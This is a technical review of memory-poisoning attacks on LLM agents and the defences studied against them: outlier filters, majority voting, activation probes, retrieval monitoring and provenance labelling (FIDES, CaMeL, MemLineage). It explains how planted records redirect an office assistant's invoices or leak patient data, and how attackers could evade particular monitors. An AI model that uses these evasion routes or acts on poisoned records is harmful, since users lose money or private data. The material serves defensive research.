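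In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack developed. A monitor that closed a case once behaviour returned to normal would have missed these attacks. The article supports testing agents over whole sequences of tasks, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rates and doesn't name the models, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

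These results concern an agent's behaviour, not the content of its records. An agent with a dormant record behaves normally until a task triggers it, so behavioural tests run before then find nothing. A filter that checks the record's text may still detect the danger, as the language-model judge often did in *MemPoison*. Delay is therefore a bigger problem for short behavioural tests than for text filters. Slow drift is harder for both to detect if each record makes only a small change that looks reasonable.

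### The dispute over MINJA

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that plants records in a shared store through normal-looking queries. They reported that it planted records in over 95% of attempts and that the full attack succeeded in over 70% on most datasets. They considered moderation ineffective because the requests contain plausible reasoning and look harmless in context.

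Sunil, Sinha and colleagues retested the attack in January 2026 on an assistant for electronic health records (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*). The attacker tried to make questions about one patient return another patient's data. The first row of the table uses two attack queries and the others use four, but going from two to four made almost no difference.

| Store before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
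|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

With just six earlier records in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, the attack almost never worked when the agent retrieved three records. It regained much of its success when the agent retrieved more, because poisoned records could rank lower and still be included.

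Sunil and colleagues have limited evidence for their inference that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records. They tested one pair of patients and one question, and their agent ranked records by how many single-character edits separate two texts, a crude measure of relevance. A new patient may also have very few records for the agent to retrieve instead of the poisoned ones. Gao and colleagues tested different attacks on Mem0 and found that, with 500 records, overall corruption was still about 21% with embedding search and about 40% when they added keyword search.

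Sunil and colleagues also built a defence that moderates inputs and outputs, then gives each candidate record a trust score from 0 to 1. They tested it on 101 poisoned queries. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, 23 candidate records reached the last check. It rejected all of them, including the benign ones, which kept poisoned records out of the store but left it empty.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence evaluated 151 candidate records and accepted 82, of which 54 were poisoned. Every accepted record had a trust score of 1, so no threshold could have separated the poisoned records from the benign ones. The defence failed even though its scoring used the dataset's correct answers, which a working assistant wouldn't have.

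The two runs don't show that moderation works in general or that it can't work. *MemPoison* tested adapted versions of both parts of this defence. Input moderation cut corruption caused by single records from 45% to 15%, and memory sanitisation cut it to 8%, so similar methods can be useful when the threshold suits the model and the records.

In the Gemini failure, one record that redirects a patient's identifier is enough to cause the wrong answer, so this isn't a case of joint harm either. Hospitals do sometimes merge or move records, so the guard needed to know whether this patient's data had really moved. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking such claims against a database that the agent can't change, which would address the problem more directly than improving how the guard reads the message.

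### Reading the whole context

One reply to the argument is to use a retrieval-time check, run just before records enter the context, that judges all the retrieved records together with the current task. In the earlier notation, it computes g(S, q) instead of g(m), so it has the inputs it needs to recognise joint harm and dormant records.

The removal experiments in *MemPoison* give this reply some support. Removing the poisoned records from the retrieved set turned 89% to 96% of the poisoned answers into clean ones, so the cause was nearly always in the text that such a check would read. But the researchers already knew which records to remove, and they didn't test a filter that had to find them by reading the whole set.

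Screening every assembled context requires many more checks than filtering records when the agent saves them. A record that enters the context in 20 sessions needs 20 checks instead of one. Each check also covers more text and delays the agent's response, and a false alarm interrupts a task instead of discarding a note.

*DriftGuard* tries to estimate how much each retrieved record contributes to a change in the agent's behaviour, which takes more computation than only flagging suspicious content. The direct way is to remove each of the K records in turn and rerun the task, which takes K extra runs. Testing every pair takes another K(K − 1)/2 runs.

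| Records retrieved | Runs to test each record | Extra runs to test each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 |

Testing records one at a time takes less computation, but it misses duplicates. If two records give the same false address, removing either one changes nothing. Removal analysis can also be slow. Gao and colleagues needed about 11 days on four graphics processors for theirs, compared with about three days for the undefended tests and all the defences.

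A useful record should change the agent's behaviour, so a large effect does not by itself show that a record is poisoned. The correct note about the client's billing office also determines where the invoice goes. The system still has to decide whether the change is bad.

### Following the trajectory

Each context can look acceptable while an agent slowly drifts, so detecting the drift may require examining the agent's whole trajectory (its sequence of actions and tool calls over one or more tasks). *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* cites an attack in which a retrieved record overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called and in what order. The order of tool calls can therefore be evidence of an attack even when the text looks harmless.

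*Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) reports that when agents use a visible memory tool to look up where to send information, an attack succeeds only if the agent recalls a stored fact before sending an email. A monitor can look for that sequence without interpreting the text of any record, which takes far less computation than rerunning the task.

The method works only if the monitor can see the memory lookup. Hermes always loads its saved notes, so it doesn't need to make a separate call to look them up. The sequence may also be common in legitimate work. An office assistant that looks up the billing office's saved address and then emails the March invoice there makes the same two calls, in the same order, as one that emails the invoice to the attacker. To distinguish the two cases, the monitor would also have to check the address.

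## Detecting poisoned records as outliers

An outlier check flags records that differ from the rest of the store. It works without a description of the attack or a way to verify whether a record is true. However, it can flag a correct record that is unusual only because it is new, such as a client's changed address. It can also miss a false note once the assistant has repeated it in ten others, because the note is then no longer unusual.

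Researchers have tried five kinds of comparison:

| What the check compares | Poison stands out if | Poison blends in if |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | It contains strings that a language model finds improbable | It is an ordinary sentence |
| Position among embeddings | The attacker planted several similar texts | The attacker planted only one |
| Agreement with other records | Most of the other retrieved records are clean | Poisoned records are in the majority |
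| The model's internal activations | It affects the model as known attacks do | It affects the model differently |
| Retrieval pattern | Very different queries retrieve it | Only one kind of query retrieves it |

The false invoice preference is a single fluent sentence that matters only when the user sends an invoice, so the checks on wording, embeddings and retrieval patterns have very little to detect.

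### Wording

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For tokens t₁ to tₙ,

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ).

A perplexity filter removes records whose perplexity under a language model is above a threshold. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. The filter targets text that software has tuned for retrieval, because tuning often produces strings that no person would write.

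The formula averages over the whole text, which helps the attacker. Suppose ordinary tokens have a probability of 1/10, and a tuned fragment contains five tokens with a probability of 1/1,000 each.

| Ordinary tokens around the fragment | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 46 |
| 30 | 19 |
| 100 | 12 |

In a text of about 100 words, the fragment hardly raises the score. Fragments of about that length were often enough for retrieval in the tests by Chang and colleagues.

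*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the perplexity of clean and planted documents and found considerable overlap. An earlier study had reported clearly different distributions.

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) tested a perplexity filter on an agent that answers questions about health records. The attack, AgentPoison, plants records that the agent retrieves when a query contains a trigger. Across four combinations of model and retriever, the agent still retrieved the poisoned records every time, and the full attack still succeeded in at least 98% of cases. Accuracy on clean tasks fell by 2 to 17 percentage points, so the filter probably removed useful records. The filter also had almost no effect on MINJA, a query-only attack.

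Tran and colleagues describe a 2025 successor, GMTP, that can detect a tuned fragment in a long text, where averaging would obscure it. GMTP masks the tokens that contribute most to a document's similarity score and tests whether a language model would have predicted them. But it detects only unnatural fragments, and a false statement about the right subject can rank well without one.

### Position among embeddings

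Attackers who plant several texts for one question often generate them in the same way, so their embeddings lie close together. TrustRAG looks for such groups among the retrieved documents with K-means, a standard clustering method. K-means divides the embeddings eᵢ into a chosen number of groups, here two, so as to minimise

Σ ‖eᵢ − μ(i)‖²,

where μ(i) is the average embedding, or centroid, of the group that contains document i. TrustRAG then removes a group if its members are suspiciously similar. In this case, the outliers are records that resemble one another too closely.

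Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and texts planted as in *PoisonedRAG*. The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer.

| Planted texts per question | No defence | Clustering only | Clustering and second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

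Clustering worked well against two or more planted texts but poorly against one, because a single planted text has no others to be grouped with. With no planted texts, clustering alone lowered accuracy from 71% to 65% on this dataset but made little difference on two others.

TrustRAG is designed to let through most documents that are planted alone. Such a document may be grouped with clean ones, and removing the group would discard them all. The system therefore also measures how many words the documents in a group share in the same order, and keeps the group if they share few.

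In the second stage, the model writes down relevant information from its training and compares it with the documents. This worked partly because the questions concerned public facts, and the model answered 70% of the questions correctly without any documents. An office assistant's model has no information from training about where its user wants invoices sent, so the second stage would have little to check the false preference against.

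Zhou and colleagues also planted documents that varied in meaning, logic and style. The attack still succeeded at most 9% of the time, but both stages were running, so the result doesn't show how well clustering alone works against such documents.

*SeCon-RAG* (2025) applies clustering to the whole collection before retrieval. With μ as the centroid of a document's cluster and m(d) as the document's embedding, it removes document d if

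sim(m(d), μ) > τ,

where τ is an adjustable threshold. The reasoning is again that planted texts share phrasing or templates. In an agent's store, however, so do many clean records. Notes saying that the January, February and March invoices went to the billing office would form a tight cluster. This filter could remove them and leave the one false preference in place.

### Agreement with other records

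RobustRAG, a 2024 defence, has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but not the answers drawn from other passages. RobustRAG limits the influence of poison without labelling any record, so its results are attack success rates, not detection rates.

If the system takes a simple majority vote over k passages, f of them poisoned, the correct answer wins when

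k − f > f.

With k = 5, the vote works with two poisoned passages but fails with three. The defence works only if most of the passages that vote are clean, which is called the clean-majority assumption. The next table compares the ideal vote with Zhou and colleagues' test of RobustRAG, which used the same dataset and model as before.

| Poisoned passages out of five | Ideal vote, correct to false | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RobustRAG |
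|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 3–2 | 93% | 46% |
| 3 | 2–3 | 97% | 63% |
| 4 | 1–4 | 98% | 75% |
| 5 | 0–5 | 98% | 83% |

RobustRAG helped at every level, but it didn't work fully up to two poisoned passages and then fail, as an ideal vote would. The ideal vote requires every clean passage to give the correct answer, and many can't. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the true answer. Suppose two passages are poisoned, each of the three clean ones has an independent 30% chance of containing the answer, and passages without an answer don't vote. The correct answer then outvotes the poison only if all three clean passages contain it, which has a probability of 0.3³, or about 3%. The tested version of RobustRAG also combines keywords instead of counting whole answers, which may make the drop after two poisoned passages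 even less sharp.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 71% to 61% and took almost 12 times as long as ordinary retrieval. They were comparing it with their own competing system, so the defence's creators might have got better results.

The majority must be clean among the records that the agent retrieves, which is a stronger condition than a mostly clean store. In the *MemoryGraft* test, poisoned records made up 9% of the store but 48% of what the agent retrieved. If each of five voting records is independently poisoned with probability p, the chance of a poisoned majority is

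P(X ≥ 3) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵,

where X is the number of poisoned records among the five. At p = 0.09 this is 0.6%, and at p = 0.48 it is 46%. Retrieved records aren't really independent, but the gap between the two figures explains why a low share of poison in the store offers little reassurance.

Tran and colleagues list a 2025 successor, ReliabilityRAG, which looks for a consistent majority and also considers each source's reliability. Two trusted documents could outweigh three unknown ones if the system can identify where each document came from.

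### A-MemGuard and its retest

A-MemGuard checks whether the records retrieved from an agent's memory agree with one another. For each record, the model explains how it bears on the current query. The system reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and relations, called a reasoning path, and scores how far that path diverges from the others. It drops records whose score exceeds a threshold. Because the paths depend on the current query, the comparison can catch a record that looks harmless on its own.

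Wei and colleagues explicitly assume that only a small fraction of the records in memory are malicious, which is their version of the clean-majority assumption. They tested the defence with GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model, usually retrieving four records.

| Attack and task | Attack success, no defence | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, health records | 100% | 6–36% |
| AgentPoison, general-knowledge questions | 28–54% | 18–43% |
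| MINJA, multiple-choice questions | 66–67% | 23–26% |

The reduction of more than 95% claimed in the abstract fits how often the health-record agent retrieved poisoned records, which fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The success rate of the complete attack fell by 64% to 94% on that task, and by only 11% to 36% on the general-knowledge questions. The change in accuracy on clean tasks ranged from a 12-point loss to a 14-point gain, but accuracy was higher than with any of the three rival defences in every configuration.

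Retrieving more records strengthened the defence. With the Llama model on health records, retrieving eight records instead of two cut the attack's success from 42% to 4% and raised clean accuracy from 47% to 66%. This fits the assumption, since most of the extra records were presumably clean and supported the correct side. Sunil and colleagues found the opposite for agents that read everything they retrieve.

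A-MemGuard did much worse on Ahad and colleagues' policy-styled documents. It detected 7 of 14 poisoned documents and blocked 8 of 10 legitimate ones, so it blocked legitimate documents at a higher rate than poisoned ones. Both rates are imprecise because the test used so few documents. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is about 49% to 94%, but even 49% would make the defence unusable for a collection of company policies.

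The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Ahad and colleagues counted legitimate records, while Wei and colleagues measured whether the agent completed clean tasks, which it can often do after losing some of those records.

Ahad and colleagues blame validators calibrated for openly adversarial language. That explanation doesn't fit A-MemGuard's published design well, because the system compares reasoning paths, not vocabulary. Another possible explanation is that a policy collection holds only one document on each subject. Records about data retention, access rights and audit trails would lead to different reasoning even if all were genuine, so there would be no consensus.

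### When copies become the norm

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few records, such as *MemoryGraft*, but fails against FARMA, which floods the store with consistent forged entries until they form the consensus. The paper proposes a competing defence, but the failure it describes follows from how voting works.

An agent's write-backs can produce the same reversal without a flood. Suppose the store holds two correct notes about where a client's invoices go, plus the false preference. A majority vote would reject the false preference 2–1. But suppose the assistant has no consensus check yet, follows the false preference for the March and April invoices, and saves a note each time. The vote is then 3–2 in the attacker's favour, and a check introduced in May would flag the two correct notes as outliers. In general, if c clean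 and p poisoned records concern a subject and c is at least p, it takes c − p + 1 more poisoned records to outvote the clean ones.

A check that runs from the start can prevent this if the early votes go against the poisoned records. The same check is much less useful for cleaning up a store that an agent has already been writing to for months.

A-MemGuard could make a reversal worse because it saves each reasoning path it flags as a lesson about a past mistake and consults those lessons before later actions. If poisoned records were in the majority, it could save correct reasoning as a mistake. Those lessons would remain after somebody deleted the poisoned records.

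Write-backs also weaken the wording check, because an agent writes its poisoned notes in the same fluent style as its clean ones. Clustering might still catch the poisoned copies because they resemble one another, but legitimate notes on a repeated task also resemble one another.

### Activations inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes its context. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) asked whether these numbers differ when a model is about to give a poisoned answer. They recorded the activations at the last input token in every layer and rescaled each one by its mean and standard deviation. They then trained a neural network to convert the rescaled activations into an embedding.

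The training used groups of three examples: an anchor xₐ, an example xₚ of the same kind (both poisoned or both correct) and an example xₙ of the other kind. The training loss is

L = max( d(xₐ, xₚ) − d(xₐ, xₙ) + margin, 0 ),

where d is the distance between embeddings. With a margin of 1, distances of 1.2 and 1.5 give a loss of 0.7, so training pushes the two kinds further apart. Distances of 1.2 and 3.0 give a loss of zero. To judge a new response, RevPRAG finds the nearest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

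RevPRAG detected 97% to 99% of poisoned responses on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, across five open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. It wrongly flagged 0.6% to 1.9% of correct responses on Natural Questions. These results are strong, but the models are old and the attacker planted five texts per question.

RevPRAG is closer to recognising known attacks than to detecting outliers, because it needs labelled examples of poisoned responses. Its training data included only cases where the model either retrieved accurate text and answered correctly, or retrieved poisoned text and gave the attacker's answer. It had no examples of the model answering correctly despite retrieving poisoned text.

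The questions again concerned public facts, so the activations may partly reflect a conflict with what the model already knows. A model that has learned that Everest is the highest mountain may differ in how it processes a passage favouring Fuji. But it has learned nothing about the user's invoices, so the false preference might not create the same conflict. Tan and colleagues didn't set out to isolate the effect of this conflict.

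RevPRAG classifies the response, so after an alarm somebody still has to find the record responsible. It also requires access to the model's internals, which operators of agents built on commercial models usually lack.

A 2026 method described by Tran and colleagues measures how much of the model's attention each passage receives and removes those with an abnormal influence on the answer. It may also remove a correct passage that dominates because it is the only one that answers the question.

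### Retrieval patterns

Ahad and colleagues propose retrieval concentration monitoring, which scores each document by how different the queries that retrieve it are, without using the document's text or its effect. In their pipeline, three agents search one store with different queries, and a planted policy does the most harm if all three retrieve it. They reason that a legitimate policy normally turns up for only one kind of query.

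For a document m and a set Q of queries, the score, which they call wide retrieval coverage, is

WRC(m) = 1 / (|Q|(|Q| − 1)) × Σ d(qᵢ, qⱼ) · 1[m is in the top k for both qᵢ and qⱼ].

The sum covers every ordered pair of different queries. The distance d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and the bracketed term is 1 if both queries retrieve the document and 0 otherwise. Suppose the distances between three queries are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

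| Queries that retrieve the document | Score |
|---|---|
| All three | (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.50 |
| The two at distance 0.4 | 0.4 / 3 = 0.13 |
| Only one | 0 |

Ahad and colleagues scored 18 poisoned and 8 legitimate documents. The poisoned financial documents scored 1.544, the poisoned health-record documents 1.485 and every legitimate document 0. This gives an AUC of 1.000. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so 1 is a perfect result.

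The highest reported scores can't come from the printed formula. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the three query embeddings, scaled to length one, then

0 ≤ ‖u₁ + u₂ + u₃‖² = 3 + 2(cos₁₂ + cos₁₃ + cos₂₃).

The three cosines must therefore add up to at least −1.5, so the average distance can be at most (3 + 1.5) / 3 = 1.5. This makes a score of 1.544 impossible, and 1.485 would require the queries to point almost as far apart as three directions can, which is very unlikely for queries about one reporting task. The reported values may be sums of the three distances instead of averages. The average distance would then be about 0.5, and the AUC wouldn't change, because dividing every score by three keeps the ranking the same.

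A perfect AUC on 26 documents is still weak evidence. Only eight of the documents were legitimate, so even with no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ahad and colleagues also set their threshold, 1.4848, on the same data, just below the lowest poisoned score. Any threshold between 0 and 1.485 would have separated these documents perfectly, but theirs could miss a poisoned document that scored only slightly lower.

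### Can an attacker avoid the monitor?

Ahad and colleagues argue that evading the monitor also weakens the attack. An attacker can lower a document's score by narrowing what it covers, but then fewer agents retrieve it. The researchers tested five kinds of narrowing on five documents. In 11 of the 25 variants, the score fell below the threshold and the attack stopped working. Across all the variants, the drop in score and the drop in attack success had a correlation of 0.858. They say that no variant escaped the monitor while remaining effective.

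The published averages cast doubt on that last claim. The variants aimed at particular agents dropped in score by an average of 1.333. If no document started above 1.544, all five variants must have lost at least 0.49 and ended well below the threshold. Yet the attack also failed in only four of them, so the fifth apparently escaped the monitor and kept at least part of its effect.

The paper's list of individual documents contains more exceptions. Of the 37 documents shown, 13 were retrieved by only two of the three queries, yet each raised the share of outputs with the prohibited identifier by 33 percentage points. Under the printed formula, such a document can score at most 0.67, so the monitor would have missed all 13. The 18 documents in the monitor's test all scored at least 1.485, which suggests that none of them was retrieved by only two queries. Evading the monitor does reduce the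 harm a document can do, but an attacker may be content with one compromised agent out of three.

A lower threshold would catch more of these documents but also raise more false alarms. Some legitimate records, such as a company-wide privacy policy or a note of the user's time zone, are useful because they apply to many tasks. The test had no such records among its eight legitimate documents, since no two different queries retrieved the same one. Some memory systems also put certain records into every context, and for those records a wide retrieval pattern is not evidence of poisoning.

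Ahad and colleagues concede that an attacker could keep every score low by planting several narrow documents, one for each agent. An assistant's own write-backs could have the same effect, since notes about the March, April and May invoices each match a narrow set of requests. The original invoice email can do all its harm with a score near zero, because only invoice-related queries have to retrieve it.

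Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, look for signs of coordination instead. Their detector examines the metadata of a batch of retrieved records, because an attacker who controls a few accounts or a data feed may leave a pattern there that the text doesn't show. This could expose a set of narrow documents that retrieval monitoring would miss. But a single poisoned email leaves no sign of coordination, and the notes an assistant writes under its influence have the same author as the assistant's clean notes. Deshmukh and Das also argue that earlier defences offer no limit on false alarms that is guaranteed from a finite number of test cases and still holds when the operator changes the language model.

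## Checking where each record came from

A provenance check uses the origin stored with a record, regardless of the record's text. This works well for the false invoice preference, an ordinary sentence that is suspicious only because it came from a stranger's email.

A record's provenance is the stored account of its origin and the chain of earlier records behind it. The agent adds a link to that chain when it derives a new record from text in its context, for example by extracting a fact or summarising a session. An integrity label shows how far the system trusts a record's origin. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual scheme, which has two labels, trusted and untrusted. The scheme comes from information-flow control, a field of computer security that has used data labels since the 1970s.

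### How labels pass between records

The basic rule is that an output takes the label of its least trusted input. With 0 for trusted and 1 for untrusted, an output y made from inputs x₁ to xₙ gets the label

ℓ(y) = max( ℓ(x₁), …, ℓ(xₙ) ).

A summary of nine messages from the user and one outside email is therefore untrusted. The rule is cautious because a language model processes its whole context together, so the software can't be sure which inputs shaped which words.

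Suppose we change the invoice example so that the user asks for a draft of the March invoice in session 9, then tells the assistant in session 14 to send it.

| Session | What the assistant does | If labels end with the session | If the store keeps labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Reads the email and saves the false preference | The email is untrusted, but the saved record has no label | The record is untrusted |
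| 9 | Retrieves the preference, drafts the invoice and saves a note of the address | The note counts as trusted | The note inherits the untrusted label |
| 14 | Retrieves only the note and prepares to send the invoice | The invoice goes to the attacker | The software stops the email or asks the user |

By session 14, the email is two derivations back, and the assistant wrote both records itself. The stored label still reaches the third cycle because it was also carried through session 9, even though nothing harmful happened in that session.

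The source label has to be stored outside the record's text, because summarising can remove signs of the source and an attacker could write "confirmed by the user" in the email. Such systems keep the label in metadata that the surrounding software writes.

### What a label can control

A label has no effect until some rule uses it. It can affect four decisions:

| Decision | Effect on the false preference | Main cost |
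|---|---|---|
| Whether to save the record | It never enters the store | The agent also loses useful facts from emails and web pages |
| How high the record ranks | It falls below trusted records on the same subject | It still comes first if nothing trusted matches |
| Whether it may act as an instruction | The assistant can report the claim but not follow it | Genuine requests in documents need the user's approval |
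| Whether it may support a sensitive action | It can appear in an answer but can't decide where an invoice goes | The software must know which records led to the action |

Source-weighted retrieval uses the label for ranking by multiplying each record's similarity by a weight for its source. In the earlier example with k = 3, the planted claim had a similarity of 0.76 and displaced the February notes at 0.71. If untrusted records have a weight of 0.8, the claim scores 0.61 and drops out of the top three. But if the assistant knows a supplier only from one email, no trusted record competes with a claim from that email, so the claim is still retrieved despite its lower score. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that source weighting did little against single records.

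The last use in the table is the most selective. It applies only when the agent is about to take an action such as making a payment, sending an email or running code. The agent can still freely read, save and discuss outside text.

### FIDES and CaMeL

Two designs from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, apply information-flow control within a task. FIDES, introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels the data an agent handles and tracks those labels as the agent works. Before each tool call, it compares the labels with a fixed policy, so whether it blocks the call doesn't depend on a model noticing the attack. FIDES also tracks confidentiality, so a policy can stop secret data from reaching an outsider.

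With CaMeL, the model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and checks where the data in each tool call came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with sandboxing, which limits the tools an agent can use. A sandboxed assistant with permission to send email can still leak data in a plausible-looking email, whereas CaMeL can allow or refuse each email depending on where the data in it came from.

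Both systems use the Dual LLM pattern, which the developer Simon Willison named in 2023. One model plans the task and never reads untrusted text. A second model reads that text but can't call tools, and the planner passes its results along without reading them. When the user asks for a summary of unread mail, the planner's steps are to fetch the messages, have the second model summarise them and show the result. The false preference might end up in the summary, but it can't add a step that sends an invoice.

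The pattern protects the plan better than it protects the values in it. If the user asks the assistant to pay a bill that arrived by email, the account number has to come from the email, and the policy must either allow that or require the user's approval. *Operationalizing CaMeL* describes CaMeL's use of Python as another weakness, because features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow through a program. The paper recommends a language built for the purpose.

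*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports that FIDES completed a wide range of tasks securely on AgentDojo, with a modest loss of usefulness compared with unprotected agents. However, AgentDojo provides little evidence about memory. In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) checked its 97 user tasks and found none that carries stored memory from one session to another.

### Labels that end with the session

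Ahad and colleagues tested whether FIDES still protects an agent that retrieves a document stored in the previous session. The document's label was gone in 101 of 110 pairs, and the attack succeeded in all of those. Within the first session, FIDES had blocked 99 of the 101 attacks that gave a usable result.

FIDES loses the labels because it keeps them in the memory of the running session and saves only the text to the store. Ahad and colleagues accept that FIDES wasn't built to cover this case, so the result shows a limit of its guarantee and doesn't contradict it.

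The proposed remedy requires two code changes. When somebody uploads a document from outside, the software labels it "external" in its metadata. When an agent later retrieves a document with that label, text-matching rules delete any directive to include particular data fields. These changes blocked 107 of the 110 attacks, or 97.3%.

The high rate depends heavily on the second change. The label determines which documents the rules apply to, but the rules block the directives, and Ahad and colleagues wrote them for the kind of directive their own attack uses. They acknowledge that an attacker could reword a directive to evade the rules. For example, "The user wants invoices sent to this address" mentions no data field, so the rules would leave it intact even if its label were correct.

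The remedy worked in all 24 financial cases in their breakdown by domain but less well on health records, where two models sometimes included patient identifiers even after the rules had removed the directive. Ahad and colleagues think these models were imitating earlier outputs in the store, and attribute this to the models' large size. Size is an unlikely explanation, since one of the two is Mistral-7B and the slightly larger Llama-3.1-8B did better. If earlier outputs were the cause, the models were following records that the label didn't cover, because the remedy marks uploads but doesn't apply the basic rule to what agents write afterwards.

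### MemLineage

MemLineage, which Ouyang and Hou presented in May 2026, stores labels and passes them on to derived records. It saves each record with its writer, its label and a list of its parents, the records that were in context when the agent wrote it. It then signs all of this together with a digital signature, a code computed with the writer's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since, so an intruder who edits a label in the database invalidates the signature. An append-only log keeps a trace of every record, even if someone later removes the record.

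A valid signature can't show that a record is safe. When an assistant turns the attacker's email into a preference, it signs that record like any other, and only the list of parents connects the record to the email.

Each parent p of a new record c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much it influenced the record. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and the new record gets

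trust(c) = max over parents p of { 1[w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p) }.

The bracketed term is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Suppose τ is 0.3 and a new record has two parents, a message from the user at level 0 and an outside email at level 3. If the email's weight is 0.6, the new record is at level 3. If the weight is 0.2, the email doesn't count and the new record is at level 0, which means it is fully trusted.

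Before a sensitive tool call, a gate looks up the labels of the records that match the call's parameters, such as a recipient or an amount. Depending on the policy, it can allow the call, refuse it, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or replace the untrusted value with one from a trusted source.

The main tests used a script in place of a language model:

| Scripted attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
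|---|---|---|---|
| A record from a writer with no registered key | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| A poisoned experience saved under the agent's name | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent's own summary of outside text | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

These results show that the mechanism works as designed, much as a software test would, but they don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

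The tests with real models were small. In one, an agent summarised an outside document in the first session and recalled the summary in the second. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the unauthorised action in 5 of 20 runs and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither did, although 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. A third model, GPT-5.2, never attempted the action, with or without a defence.

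Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking cases from AgentDojo with GPT-5.3-Codex. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in one of the six. When they set the agent to treat records in tool outputs as trusted instructions, the attack succeeded in all six. With MemLineage, it failed in every case under both settings.

Signing and checking take little time. Saving a record took 0.21 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved records took 0.72, while a call to a large model typically takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. Saving would take longer if a second model estimated the weights, because every save would need an extra model call. Producing a proof that a record is in the log could also take longer in use, since it took 18 times as long with 256 entries as with 16. The paper describes this growth as logarithmic, but the measurements look closer to proportional, and at that rate a proof for 100,000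 entries would take about 0.12 seconds.

### How MemLineage can lose a label

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any chain in which every weight exceeds the threshold. The proof follows directly from the rule, so the protection depends on whether the weights and lists of parents are correct.

Weights can fade over a long chain. In one scripted test, the second model gave the first derivation a weight of 0.9 and each later one 70% of the weight before it:

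| Derivations from the email | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the label remains through four derivations and disappears at the fifth. MemLineage then fully trusts the record, as it does any record without a parent above the threshold. An attacker could get the same result sooner by making the outside text seem less influential than the trusted text around it.

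A missing parent has the same effect, and agents may often leave parents out. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) audited 400 memories that two memory-writing systems had produced from long conversations. The passages the systems cited were not enough to support 42.5% of the memories from one dataset and 51% from the other. A search of the earlier conversation found the missing support for about 60% of these. So the systems had left out available evidence for more than a quarter of all the memories.

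By default, MemLineage treats everything from the most recent retrieval as a possible parent instead of relying on the agent to list parents. This catches more parents, but it could still miss a record that the agent retrieved earlier in the same session.

Stricter settings blocked the scripted versions of all three failures. One of them blocks any sensitive action based on a record with no listed parents. It also blocked a harmless reminder that the user had dictated, because such a reminder has no parents to list.

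An attacker might also influence which value the assistant chooses without supplying that value. For example, the attacker could plant a note that a client now wants its invoices sent to its Lisbon office, and the assistant could then take that office's genuine address from a trusted contact list. Every parameter would come from a trusted source, even though the attacker had chosen the recipient. In all the parameter tests that Ouyang and Hou report, the attacker supplied the values, so the tests don't show whether the gate would catch this.

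### When almost everything is untrusted

Applying the basic rule strictly prevents labels from being lost, but it also spreads the untrusted label to records that deserve trust (over-labelling). Suppose each session builds on a record from the previous one, and everything written in a session that reads outside text is labelled untrusted. If each session independently has a 30% chance of reading outside text, the chance that a chain of n sessions stays trusted throughout is 0.7ⁿ.

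| Sessions in the chain | 30% read outside text | 10% read outside text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 34% | 73% |
| 5 | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 12% |

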